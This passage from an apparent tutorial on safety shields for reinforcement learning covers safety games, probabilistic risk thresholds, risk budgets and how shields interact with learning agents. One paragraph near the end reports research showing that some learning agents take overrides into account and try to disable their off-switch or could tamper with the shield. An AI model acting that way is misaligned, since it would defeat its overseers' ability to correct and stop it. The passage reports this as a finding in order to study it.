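1. In the first round, suppose that the valve has been open for one or two seconds and the tank holds 98 or 99 litres. Closing the valve would break the three-second rule, and leaving it open could add 2 litres and overflow the tank. These four states are dangerous. So are the two states in which the valve has been closed for one or two seconds and only 1 litre is left.
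2. In the second round, suppose that the valve has been open for one second at 96 or 97 litres. It has to stay open, and a second later the level could be 98 or 99, which the first round found to be dangerous. In the same way, a valve that has been closed for one second at 2 litres could be at 1 litre after the next. This adds three states.
3. The third round adds nothing. With 94 litres and a valve that has been closed for a while, for example, opening it could lead to one of the dangerous states, but the agent can simply leave it closed.

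| Time at current setting | Dangerous if open | Dangerous if closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 96 to 99 litres | 1 or 2 litres |
| 2 seconds | 98 or 99 litres | 1 litre |
| 3 seconds or more | none | none |

Only nine states within the allowed levels are dangerous, and all of them result from switching the valve at the wrong time. The remaining states form the *winning region* W, from which the agent can stay safe forever. In symbols, W is the largest set of states for which

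W = Safe ∩ {s : for some action a, every state that a can lead to from s is in W}.

The word "largest" is necessary because the empty set also satisfies the equation. The backward computation finds the largest solution because it removes a state only when the agent has no safe action left there. It must stop because there are finitely many states to remove.

The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on safety and accountability in autonomous systems, also cites the classical results that the least restrictive winning strategy is unique and depends only on the current state of the game. The strategy needs no record of earlier states because the automaton already tracks how long the valve has kept its setting.

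Rules about speed and other rates of change can require a shield to consider more past states. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) gives an algorithm whose permitted set depends on the last k states. When k = 1, it is the ordinary safety game. Its running time grows with |S|^(k+1) · |A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, so each additional step of history multiplies the running time by |S|.

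### The permitted actions

The shield permits an action if every outcome the abstraction allows is in the winning region, and blocks it otherwise. For the tank, this leads to two thresholds.

The shield forbids opening a closed valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and the level can rise by up to 2 litres per second. If the agent opened it at 94 litres, the level could reach 94 + 3 × 2 = 100. At 93, the level can reach only 99 before the agent is allowed to close the valve, after which the level cannot rise.

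The shield forbids closing an open valve when the level is below 4 litres. From 3 litres, the level could fall to 3 − 3 × 1 = 0 in the three seconds before the agent may open the valve again, while from 4 litres at least 1 litre would remain. The agent can then open the valve, and the level will not fall because the inflow is at least 1 litre per second and the outflow at most 1. This last step is necessary because the level could stay above 0 for the three seconds and still end in a state with no safe action.

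The same computation shows when the agent has to switch. A valve that has been open for at least three seconds must close at 98 litres, because 98 + 2 = 100, and one that has been closed for at least three seconds must open at 1 litre, because 1 − 1 = 0. Between these limits, the shield leaves the decision to the agent. At 50 litres, for example, an agent that has kept its setting for three seconds may choose whichever setting saves the most energy.

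The designers specified only the limits of the tank and the three-second rule, and the algorithm derived these numbers. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019) instead includes the thresholds in the rule for a tank whose controller can also regulate the outflow. The controller must turn the inflow on below 4 litres and off above 93. This rule is simpler to read but harder to maintain. If someone fitted a valve that lets in up to 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 could raise the level to 93 + 9 = 102. Designers who derive the thresholds would only have to change the abstraction and rerun the algorithm, which would forbid opening the valve above 90.

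Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second. They then trained agents with Q-learning and SARSA, two standard value-based algorithms. All the agents found an optimal policy, but those with a shield found one much sooner.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an ordinary training script that performs all of these steps for a small grid world, from generating the model to passing the set of permitted actions to the learner as a mask.

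### The first guarantee: correctness

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is *correct*, which means that every run the agent, shield and environment can produce together satisfies the specification, and that the shield always permits at least one action.

The proof is by induction on the steps of the run. Suppose the game is in the winning region. By definition, the agent then has at least one action whose outcomes are all in the winning region, so the permitted set is not empty. The shield permits only such actions, so the next state is also in the winning region, and the same argument applies there. Since the winning region contains no violations, none can occur. The proof holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so it covers an untrained agent, a well-trained one, and one that tries to empty the tank.

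Testing cannot guarantee that an agent will always obey a safety rule. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on a simple navigation task and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verification program, which analyses a neural network's behaviour for all possible inputs, found situations in which each would collide. In another set of runs, the five agents' collision rates ranged from 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and were zero with one.

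The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The specification is a safety property and covers everything that matters.** The tank's shield will not keep the water from getting too hot, because no rule mentions temperature.
- **The environment is an MDP, and the abstraction includes everything it can do.** If a new tap allowed 2 litres per second to flow out, closing the valve at 4 litres could empty the tank within two seconds. The proof allows for this possibility. It shows that the rule can fail only after the environment has done something that the abstraction excludes.
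- **The run starts in the winning region.** If someone installs the shield one second after the valve has closed, with 2 litres in the tank, no choice of actions can guarantee safety.
- **The shield receives the correct label at every step and controls the action that reaches the environment.** A broken level sensor or a jammed valve would invalidate the proof unless the abstraction allows for such faults.

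Designers can relax the last assumption if they know how late the readings arrive. *Towards Responsible AI* describes an algorithm for delayed observations that permits an action only if it is safe in every state the system could have reached since the reading was taken. Suppose the tank's level reading is one second old. An open valve may have added 2 litres since then, so the agent would have to close it at a reading of 96 litres instead of 98. The shield is still correct, but it allows the agent fewer actions.

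Alshiekh and colleagues also assume that the agent can observe the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve has been open. They use this assumption to show that the agent's learning still converges. The correctness proof doesn't need it.

### The second guarantee: minimal interference

A correct shield could still block far more actions than it needs to. The second guarantee, *minimal interference*, is that the shield blocks an action only if every correct shield based on the same abstraction must block it.

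For the proof, suppose the shield blocks some action. The environment can then force a violation after that action, using only moves the abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment in which each of these moves has a positive probability. Since the rule is a safety property, the violation takes a finite number of steps, so the product of their probabilities is also positive. In this second environment, the action therefore carries some risk of a violation, no matter what the agent does afterwards.

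This second environment is consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, so the shield cannot distinguish it from the real one. A shield that permitted the action would be incorrect in at least one of the two environments.

In a hypothetical environment, an open valve raises the tank's level by 0, 1 or 2 litres per second, each with probability 1/3. An agent that opens the valve at 94 litres will overflow the tank if the level rises by 2 litres three times in a row, which has a probability of 1/27, or about 4%. A shield that permitted the action would be unsafe in this environment, even if the real tank never fills that fast.

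Minimal interference requires the same assumptions as correctness, plus two more. Every behaviour in the abstraction must count as a real possibility, and the designers must accept no risk. If they accepted a 5% chance of an overflow and knew that the probabilities above were right, the shield would not need to block the action at 94 litres.

The guarantee therefore depends on the abstraction, and a shield can block actions that are harmless in reality. Suppose a small leak always drains at least half a litre per second. The level can then rise by at most 1.5 litres per second, so opening the valve at 95 litres would bring it to 99.5 at worst. A shield built on the original abstraction, which allows for zero outflow, still blocks this action. Designers who learn about the leak can add it to the abstraction and compute a new shield with a higher threshold.

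Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar pair of guarantees for probabilistic rules in models whose transition probabilities are uncertain. Their shield admits every policy that is safe under the worst probabilities in the model, and no others. When they estimated the probabilities from data, agents earned higher returns with more samples while remaining safe. This fits the tank example, where better knowledge of the environment also lets a shield permit more.

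### How a coarse abstraction blocks harmless actions

An abstraction that is accurate about every flow rate can still be too strict if its states are too large. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) describe the usual method of dividing continuous quantities, such as position and speed, into a grid of cells. They treat a cell as safe only if every point in it is safe, and they assume that the system can move from one cell to another if it can do so from at least one point in the first.

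Suppose the tank's designers use ranges of 10 litres instead of 1. A tank in the 40–50 range could hold exactly 40 litres. After one second with the valve closed, it could hold 39, which is in the 30–40 range. The abstraction doesn't record that the level is near the top of that range, so it allows for a drop to the 20–30 range in the next second and to the 10–20 range in the third. The real level can fall by at most 3 litres in those three seconds.

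The table gives the results of the backward computation for different ranges, with the formula's limits of 0 and 100 litres. It applies to a valve that has kept its setting for at least three seconds. The lowest range is always unsafe because it includes an empty tank.

| Size of each range | Levels at which the agent may open the valve | Levels at which it may close the valve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 1 to 94 | 4 or more |
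| 10 litres | 10 to 70 | 40 or more |
| 20 litres | 20 to 40 | 80 or more |
| 25 litres | never | never |

With ranges of 10 litres, the game shrinks from 602 states to 62, but the shield forbids closing the valve at 35 litres, even though doing so is harmless. With ranges of 25 litres, the winning region is empty, so the algorithm classes every state as dangerous, even a half-full tank, and there is no shield to compute. Every shield in the table is correct and minimally interfering for its own abstraction.

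Even with ranges of 1 litre, the shield blocks a few safe actions. At 93.5 litres, opening the valve could raise the level to 99.5 at most, which satisfies the formula. But the published automaton treats everything above 99 as a violation, so its shield blocks the action.

Smaller cells reduce the problem, but their number grows quickly when the system has several dimensions. Halving the cell width doubles the number of cells for a single quantity like the water level and multiplies it by 16 for a system with four such quantities. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool for computing shields that allows a different cell width in each dimension, so designers can use small cells only where precision matters. The paper also proves that a shield for the grid carries over to the real system. To apply the shield, the agent looks up the cell containing its current state and uses that cell's permitted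 set.

Rectangular grid cells often fit badly with the way a system moves. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) keeps the cells large but changes the coordinates to follow the motion more closely, so a coarse grid can be precise enough.

It can also be difficult to work out which cells an action leads to. Brorholt and colleagues study a player who must keep a ball bouncing by deciding every tenth of a second whether to hit it. The player loses 1 point for each hit and 1,000 points if the ball comes to rest. An agent trained with these penalties alone learned to use few hits, but its strategy was not safe. To build a shield, the researchers needed to know where the ball could go from each cell of a grid over height and speed. No algorithm can always compute this exactly for systems of this general type, so they simulated the motion from several points in each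 cell and recorded where it led.

Sampling makes the method practical for complicated systems, but it can miss a possible movement, leaving out of the abstraction something the environment can do. Unlike overly large cells, which make a shield unnecessarily strict, a missed movement can make it unsafe. Because of this risk, Brorholt and colleagues support their shields with statistical tests and do not claim to prove them safe.

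## Setting an acceptable risk

Suppose the valve of the hot-water tank sometimes jams open, so the abstraction must allow for this. The agent must eventually open the valve to keep the tank from running dry, and in the worst-case game the environment can then jam it until the tank overflows. Every state is therefore dangerous, so no shield exists.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a general problem with sensors and actuators, which fail rarely but can cause a catastrophe when they do. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic, and one in which they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. Other aircraft pose a similar problem for a drone, which can't rule out a collision with one that flies very erratically.

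A *probabilistic shield* accounts for how likely each outcome is and permits an action if the risk is small enough. The designers choose a *risk threshold* ε, the highest probability of a violation they will accept, and a *horizon* h, the number of future steps over which the shield calculates the risk. The horizon is usually finite because almost any possible failure will happen eventually. If the valve has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming each second, it is certain to jam at some point, but the chance that it jams within the next hour is only about 0.36%.

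### Computing the risk of an action

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. The shield assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, so it computes the *lowest achievable* probability of a violation. Let x(s, h) be that probability when the agent is in state s with h steps to go:

- x(s, h) = 1 if s is a violation.
- x(s, 0) = 0 if s is not a violation.
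- Otherwise, x(s, h) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

The risk of an action a is the sum in the last line, without the minimum. The shield permits a if this risk is at most ε. The computation starts with zero steps to go and works up to h. Its running time is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

Suppose the drone from the first section can fly only north or east, the wind pushes it off course with a probability of 5%, and the only buildings are in cells 5A and 5B. From 3A, flying east leads to 4A, or to 4B if the wind interferes. From 4A, flying north leads to 4B, or into the building in 5B if the wind interferes. Flying east from 4A always hits a building. From 4B, the drone can continue north without risk.

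| Cell and action | Risk within one step | Risk within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3A, north | 0 | 0 |
| 3A, east | 0 | 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.0475 |
| 4A, north | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4A, east | 1 | 1 |

With a horizon of two steps and a threshold of 0.05, the drone may fly east from 3A and then north past the building. With a threshold of 0.03, the shield blocks the eastward move, so the drone has to go north from 3A.

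### Absolute and relative thresholds

The threshold in this example is *absolute*, meaning it is the same in every state. If the drone ends up in 4A with a threshold of 0.03, neither action qualifies, so the designers need a fallback, such as landing or taking the safest action available. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a slightly more lenient shield. When no action meets the threshold, it permits every action within a set range of the one that comes closest.

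*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem by comparing each action with the safest one available in the same state. Its shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk. At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, at δ = 0.5 it permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and at δ = 0 it permits everything. A higher δ is therefore stricter, whereas a higher ε is more lenient. The safest action always qualifies, so the agent always has at least one permitted action.

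A relative threshold can be too lenient in bad situations and too strict in good ones. If the safest action has a 30% risk, a shield with δ = 0.5 permits actions with a risk of 60%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk, however small. In 3A, where flying north carries no risk, the drone could never fly east. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) reports this problem in all its test environments. Each had a policy with zero risk, and the relative shield permitted no risky choice, whatever the value of δ.

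An absolute threshold therefore suits designers who have a specific accident rate in mind. A relative threshold works better in environments where the agent will sometimes be in serious danger whatever it does and must still pick the least bad action.

### Taking a risk again after surviving it

Both kinds of threshold apply to one decision at a time, and an agent makes many decisions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains the difficulty with an agent that chooses between actions A and B. The probability of a violation within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and any policy that takes B at most once meets this limit. Suppose the agent has taken B once and nothing has gone wrong. The article considers three rules for whether it may take B again:

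- **Permit B.** If the agent takes A from now on, the risk that still lies ahead is within the limit.
- **Permit B only if the agent has not taken it before.** This keeps the risk of the whole run within the limit. Such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they hold a past risk against the agent even though it came to nothing.
- **Never permit B.** This works in the example, but in general it leads to states where the shield blocks every action even though safe policies exist.

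Jansen and colleagues considered the strictest kind of rule, which assumes the agent will make the worst possible choices after the current action. An action that passes this test is acceptable whatever the agent does later, but they warned that a shield using this rule may block every action.

The article adopts the rule that permits B again, which most probabilistic shields also follow. This rule extends the principle behind absolute shields, which permit any action after which the agent can still satisfy the specification. An agent that has survived B is also in the same position as one that reached the same state without risk, so it may seem odd to treat them differently.

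But an accident rate also counts the agents that have already crashed. Suppose action A never causes a crash and action B causes one 10% of the time, the most the shield allows. If 1,000 drones take B, 100 crash. If the remaining 900 take B again, another 90 crash. After four rounds, about 344 of the original 1,000 have crashed, even though the shield approved every action.

The shield permits this because it assumes the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step. It makes the same assumption at the next step, even though the agent has already acted otherwise. Small risks add up in the same way. A threshold of 0.03 would permit an agent to take an independent 3% risk at each of 20 steps, but the probability of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

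Heck and colleagues measured how far such shields can miss an overall limit. They tested one that permits an action if its risk exceeds the lowest available risk by no more than a fixed amount. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, this shield permitted every action a reward-seeking agent chose, and the probability of a violation was 47.9%, the same as with no shield. A shield that accounted for the whole run kept the probability at 1% while permitting 79% of the agent's choices. In another task, where the agent had to cross a slippery corridor past a pit, the fixed-amount shield was much too strict, permitting only 2% of the agent's choices although the 10% limit allowed about 20%.

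### A drone in the wind

An agent does not necessarily take every risk that a shield permits. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, each cell of the delivery drone's map has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone that way. The shields used a 20-step horizon and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Another agent trained without a shield.

The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow passage where the risk of hitting a building was relatively high. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the agents also flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, the agent had to go all the way around, which was the longest route and resulted in a lower final reward.

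Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The agents that could take some risk also learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded agent and the one with a threshold of 0. The shield ruled out the most dangerous routes, so these agents had less to explore, but they could still take a reasonably direct path.

The drone lost reward for crashes and extra steps, so it had no incentive to linger near buildings and use up its permitted risk. With an agent that earned more reward by flying close to a wall at every step, the same thresholds might have permitted many more crashes. The demonstration shows that accepting a little risk can be beneficial on one map, but not that a threshold of 0.03 keeps the risk of a whole delivery below 3%.

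### A risk budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a guarantee for the whole run by adding a number q to the agent's state. This number is the highest probability of a violation that the agent is still allowed from now on, and it starts at the overall limit p.

At each step, the agent chooses its action probabilities π(a) and also a new budget α(s′) for every state it might reach next. The shield enforces two conditions:

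1. The expected next budget is at most the current one: Σ π(a) · P(s′ | s, a) · α(s′) ≤ q, where the sum runs over all actions and next states.
2. No budget is lower than the risk the agent cannot avoid: α(s′) ≥ β(s′), where β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a violation from s′.

In a violating state β is 1, so the budget there must also be 1, which makes the risk of a crash count against the current budget. In the earlier example with actions A and B, suppose the overall limit is 0.1. If the agent takes B, it crashes with probability 0.1 and survives with probability 0.9. The first condition becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × α ≤ 0.1, where α is the budget after surviving. This budget must therefore be 0, so the agent can only take A from then on.

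With a limit of 0.15, the remaining budget would be 0.05 / 0.9, or about 0.056. This is too small for the agent to take B again with certainty, but it may take B with a probability of 0.56 and otherwise take A. Of 1,000 drones, 100 crash the first time. About 500 of the 900 survivors take B again and 50 of them crash, for a total of 150.

The guarantee follows by induction. Before the first step, the probability that a violation has already happened is 0, which is within any budget. If the probability of a violation within n steps is at most the budget in every state, then the probability within n + 1 steps is at most the expected next budget, which the first condition keeps at or below the current budget. The bound holds for every n, and therefore for runs of unlimited length, so the designers do not need to choose a horizon. It applies whether or not the agent has been trained. Hamel-De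 le Court and colleagues also prove that, if β is exact, the best policy under this shield earns as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit.

This may seem to contradict a theorem by Heck and colleagues, which states that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield both guarantees the limit and leaves every safe policy unchanged. In their example, the limit is 0.5 and the environment sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and one that leads to certain failure. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one of the states is safe, because it fails with probability 0.5, but an agent that would take it in both always fails. The shield observes only the state that the agent has reached, so it cannot distinguish between the two agents.

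The budget avoids this problem because the agent has to allocate the risk before it knows which state it will reach. It can assign a budget of 1 to one state and 0 to the other, or divide the risk between them, but it cannot assign 1 to both. Ordinary shields receive only the agent's choice in the current state, and the theorem applies to them. Heck and colleagues therefore build ordinary shields by adding permitted choices one at a time, checking after each addition that the overall limit still holds. The resulting shields respect the limit, but which safe policies they permit depends on the order of the additions.

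The budget method requires designers to know the transition probabilities that matter for safety, although Hamel-De le Court and colleagues later extended it to probabilities estimated from data. The values of β must also not be too low, or the agent could enter a state with a smaller budget than the danger there requires. The usual way to compute these values starts at zero and approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. The 2025 paper instead uses *interval iteration*, which also computes an upper bound. Because the agent has to learn how to allocate budgets as well as how to act, it may learn more slowly.

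Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in six small environments, with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. They combined the shield with PPO and compared it with ordinary PPO and two algorithms that learn to respect a cost limit, PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training and testing. It learned only slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO in most environments, except for two tasks in which the agent has to get past a field of lava. Ordinary PPO immediately learned to walk straight ahead, while the shielded agent needed much longer to find the safe way round. In a version of Pac-Man, the shield handled more than 100,000 states after leaving out the positions of the coins, which do not affect safety.

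PPO-Lagrangian and CPO learned to stay within the limits but did poorly on reward in every environment. The researchers suspected that the strict limits slowed them down, so they repeated the comparison with a limit of 50%. CPO then found the best policy in two environments, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. In four others, neither algorithm succeeded within a million steps. The environments are small grids and simple simulations with known probabilities, so the results are limited evidence of how the method would perform on a real robot.

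A simpler way to protect the whole run is to divide the limit among the steps in advance. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a separate threshold for each step and requires that the thresholds add up to no more than the overall limit. For a limit of 3% and a run of 20 steps, each step could have a threshold of 0.15%. The guarantee holds if the shield computes the risks correctly and a backup policy could keep the run within the limit from the start.

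The agent does not need to manage a budget, but it also cannot save unused risk for later. With a threshold of 0.15%, the shield would block an action with a 2% risk even if the agent would take it only once. In the drone example, where flying past the building has a 5% risk, dividing almost any reasonable limit evenly would have the same effect as forbidding all risk.

### Choosing the horizon and the threshold

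*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, recommend at least making it longer than the number of steps between decisions. For example, a robot that can only turn at the end of a corridor needs a shield whose horizon extends past that point.

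If the horizon is too short, the agent will keep getting into situations where every action is risky. In the drone table, flying east from 3A has a risk of 0 with a horizon of one step, so even a shield with a threshold of 0 permits it. The drone then arrives in 4A, where the safest action has a 5% risk.

Jansen and colleagues saw the same problem in Pac-Man, where their shield looked ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts the agent won no games with or without the shield. Several ghosts could surround Pac-Man, and a ten-step lookahead was too short to detect the trap in time. The shield still helped Pac-Man survive longer, and the average score in the largest maze rose from −129 to 340.

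A longer horizon takes more computation. Computing the shield for the largest maze took almost six hours on a single processor core, even with a horizon of ten steps. Errors in the model also accumulate over a longer horizon. Because the risk of a violation can only grow with the number of steps, the same threshold becomes stricter. If even the safest policy has a 0.1% risk at each step, its risk is about 2% over 20 steps and about 5% over 50. A threshold of 3% would then allow some actions with a 20-step horizon but none with a 50-step one. Designers who change the horizon should therefore reconsider the threshold.

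The best starting point for choosing a threshold is the number of accidents the designers would accept over a whole run. A shield with a risk budget can use this number directly. If the threshold is instead fixed for each step, the designers have to account for risk accumulating over the run, and they should simulate complete runs and count the violations to check the overall limit. The simulations should include agents that seek reward aggressively, since a cautious agent may never take the risks the shield allows.

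When the threshold is too high, the shield rarely blocks anything, and violations are about as common as without a shield. When it is too low, the agent takes long detours, stops making progress or often has to use the fallback action. Frequent fallbacks can also mean that the horizon is too short. A longer horizon is worth trying before a higher threshold, because the shield may then steer the agent away from danger earlier.

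Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening the shield temporarily when the agent stops making progress, and restoring the original setting once it moves on. This is easy to do because the shield stores the risk of each action, so only the threshold has to change. But an agent may be stuck because every promising route is dangerous, and loosening the shield then opens those routes. Designers who use this method should count the additional risk towards the limit for the whole run.

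## Connecting the shield to the learning agent

A safety game or a risk threshold determines which actions the agent may take in each state. Designers must also decide how to restrict the agent to those actions and what it should learn when it tries to take a disallowed one.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act at either of two points in a step:

```
Pre-shield:   state → shield → permitted set → agent → action → environment
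Post-shield:  state → agent → proposed action → shield → executed action → environment
```

A *pre-shield* gives the agent the set of permitted actions, Perm(s), in each state s. The agent then draws its action a from a policy π(a | s, Perm(s)) that assigns zero probability to every action outside the set. For a finite list of actions, this is the masking calculation described earlier.

A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and then checks the choice. If the agent proposes a, the executed action e is

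e = a if a is in Perm(s), and e = ψ(s, a) otherwise,

where ψ is a rule that picks a replacement from Perm(s).

Pre-shields and post-shields are equally safe, because both let only permitted actions reach the environment. A pre-shield has to work out the whole permitted set at every step, which for a finite list takes time proportional to the number of actions. It also requires agent software that accepts a mask. A post-shield with a ready-made fallback only has to check one action per step. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a post-shield also works with an agent that has finished training, and that the agent needs no information about the shield.

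### Choosing the replacement

Suppose a drone can choose its speed towards a wall, from −4 metres per second (backing away) to 4. The shield currently permits speeds up to 2, and the agent proposes 3.

| Replacement rule | Executed action | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Random safe action | e drawn uniformly from Perm(s) | any speed from −4 to 2 |
| Fixed fallback | e = f(s), where f is a controller known to be safe | 0 (hover) |
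| Next-ranked choice | e = the first of the agent's choices a₁, a₂, … that is in Perm(s) | 1, if the agent's ranking is 3, 2.5, 1 |
| Projection | e = the x in Perm(s) with the smallest distance ‖x − a‖ | 2 |

A fixed fallback action needs the least computation. Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible option when there is no time to compute the set of permitted actions. A random action from that set gives the agent more varied experience, but the shield must be able to sample from it.

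Neither rule takes the task into account. Hovering in front of a wall is safe, but it doesn't deliver the package. A ranking uses what the agent has learned about the task. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this on a 15 × 9 grid, where a robot had to visit two regions without hitting a wall or another moving robot. Only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones found the best path.

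Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, object that designers have to decide in advance how many actions to rank. Their shield checks the agent's plan several steps ahead. If the plan is unsafe, the program simulates the agent and the shield together, updates a temporary copy of the agent's value estimates for nearby states, and uses the updated estimates to choose a safe action. In grid worlds, even a short lookahead could be enough to find the best path. Unlike an ordinary shield, this method needs a model that predicts rewards.

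Projection executes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. This requires a meaningful measure of distance between actions, which exists for speeds but not for discrete choices such as "open the door" and "wait".

The limits on the action often come from a *control barrier function*, a function h(s) that is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The agent may only take actions that satisfy dh/dt ≥ −αh, which keeps h from falling too fast. In the simplest version, α is a positive constant. For a drone that must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, h = x − 1, where x is its distance from the wall in metres. Flying towards the wall at speed v lowers h at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(x − 1). With α = 0.5 per second, the drone may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 5 metres away and 0.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, and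 it must stop at 1 metre.

If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, finding the nearest permitted action is a standard optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Finding h is the hard part, especially when obstacles move. The other common method is *model predictive control*, which searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a region where the system can stay safe indefinitely. The shield picks the sequence whose first action is closest to the agent's proposal, then executes that action.

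The replacement rule also affects exploration. If the drone tries speeds uniformly between −4 and 4, a quarter of its proposals exceed the limit. Projection changes all of these to 2, the fallback changes them to 0, and random replacement spreads them over the permitted speeds. Krasowski and colleagues found that projecting to the edge of the permitted set often made the set smaller at the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row could therefore leave the agent with very little choice.

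### What the agent should learn from a replacement

After a replacement, the agent has proposed one action and the environment has responded to another. Suppose the drone proposes flying east into a building, the shield sends it north instead, and it receives a reward r. The learning algorithm can use this experience in several ways:

- **Credit the executed action.** North receives r, as if the agent had chosen it.
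- **Credit the proposed action.** East receives r, as if flying east had led to this result.
- **Penalise the proposal.** East receives r − p, where p is a penalty for needing the shield.

An algorithm can also combine these approaches. Alshiekh and colleagues always update the agent with the reward for the executed action, then make a second update for the action the agent proposed, using either the reward or a punishment. An agent that ranks three actions, all unsafe, can therefore make four updates from one step, one for each ranked action and one for the action executed instead.

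Crediting the proposed action can make an unsafe proposal optimal. Let Q(s, x) be the expected return of a permitted action x, and let ψ(x | s) be the probability that the shield picks x as the replacement. An unsafe proposal u then has the value

Q(s, u) = Σ ψ(x | s) · Q(s, x),

where the sum runs over the permitted actions. Suppose north is worth 8 and west is worth 5. If the shield always replaces east with north, east is also worth 8. A policy that proposes flying into the building every time is then optimal, and further training gives the agent no reason to change it. This does no harm while the shield is running, but the agent depends on it.

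With random replacement, east is worth the average of 8 and 5, or 6.5, so the best policy proposes north. In general, an unsafe proposal is optimal only if every replacement the shield might choose is a best permitted action. This is always true when only one action is permitted.

A penalty of p removes the tie by making the unsafe proposal worth at least p less than the best permitted action, so an optimal policy never proposes the unsafe action. A trained agent might still propose it because its estimates are imperfect. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield active after training, whichever update they use.

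Crediting only the executed action teaches the agent about north but nothing about east. Whether this update is valid depends on the algorithm. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions that another policy chose. *On-policy* algorithms, such as PPO, assume that the agent's current policy chose the actions in the training data. This assumption fails if the policy proposes east 90% of the time and north 10%, but the drone flies north at every step in the data.

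The update rule can also affect whether the agent learns to avoid being overruled. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that some common algorithms completely ignore changes to their actions, while others try to avoid changes that reduce their reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes two versions of SARSA, an algorithm that estimates an action's value partly from the value of the next action. If the update uses the next action the agent chose, the agent ignores future overrides. If it uses the action the environment executed, the agent takes overrides into account and tries to disable its off-switch. The second kind of agent might just keep away from buildings where the shield often intervenes, but it would be a concern if it could tamper with the shield.

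### When learning still converges

A shield changes the environment that the agent learns in. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions, while a post-shield leaves them available but changes their effects. With a post-shield, the probability of reaching s′ after an unsafe proposal becomes Σ ψ(x | s) · P(s′ | s, x), the average over the possible replacement actions x, and the expected reward is averaged in the same way.

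The result is still an MDP, so Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield if two conditions hold.

The shield's behaviour must stay the same throughout training. It may choose replacements at random, with probabilities that depend on the state and the agent's ranking, but those probabilities must stay fixed. A program that loosens the risk threshold whenever the agent gets stuck could break this condition, as could a human supervisor who gradually becomes more lenient.

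The agent must also observe the shield's state. Under the water tank's three-second rule, "close" sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, and an agent that observes only "50 litres, valve open" cannot distinguish the two cases. Designers can solve this by adding the time since the last switch to the agent's observations. For a simple rule such as "never collide", the current state of the environment often determines which actions are permitted, and the agent then needs no extra information.

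The agent converges to the best policy the shield allows. If the shield is too strict, that policy may earn much less reward than the best safe policy.

### A benchmark on two control tasks

In a study published in 2022 and revised in 2023, Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, could move only in a vertical plane and was subject to random disturbances. All the methods used the same set of safe states.

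The researchers trained each combination ten times with different random seeds, using five algorithms: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, DQN, and the off-policy continuous-action algorithms TD3 and SAC. None of the agents with a provably safe method violated the safety rule. Without such a method, the three continuous-action algorithms still had violation rates of 94% to 96% on the quadrotor after training, although discrete PPO had none.

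The table shows quadrotor results from 30 test episodes after training. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the intervention rate is in brackets. In the columns without a penalty, the reward is credited to the proposed action.

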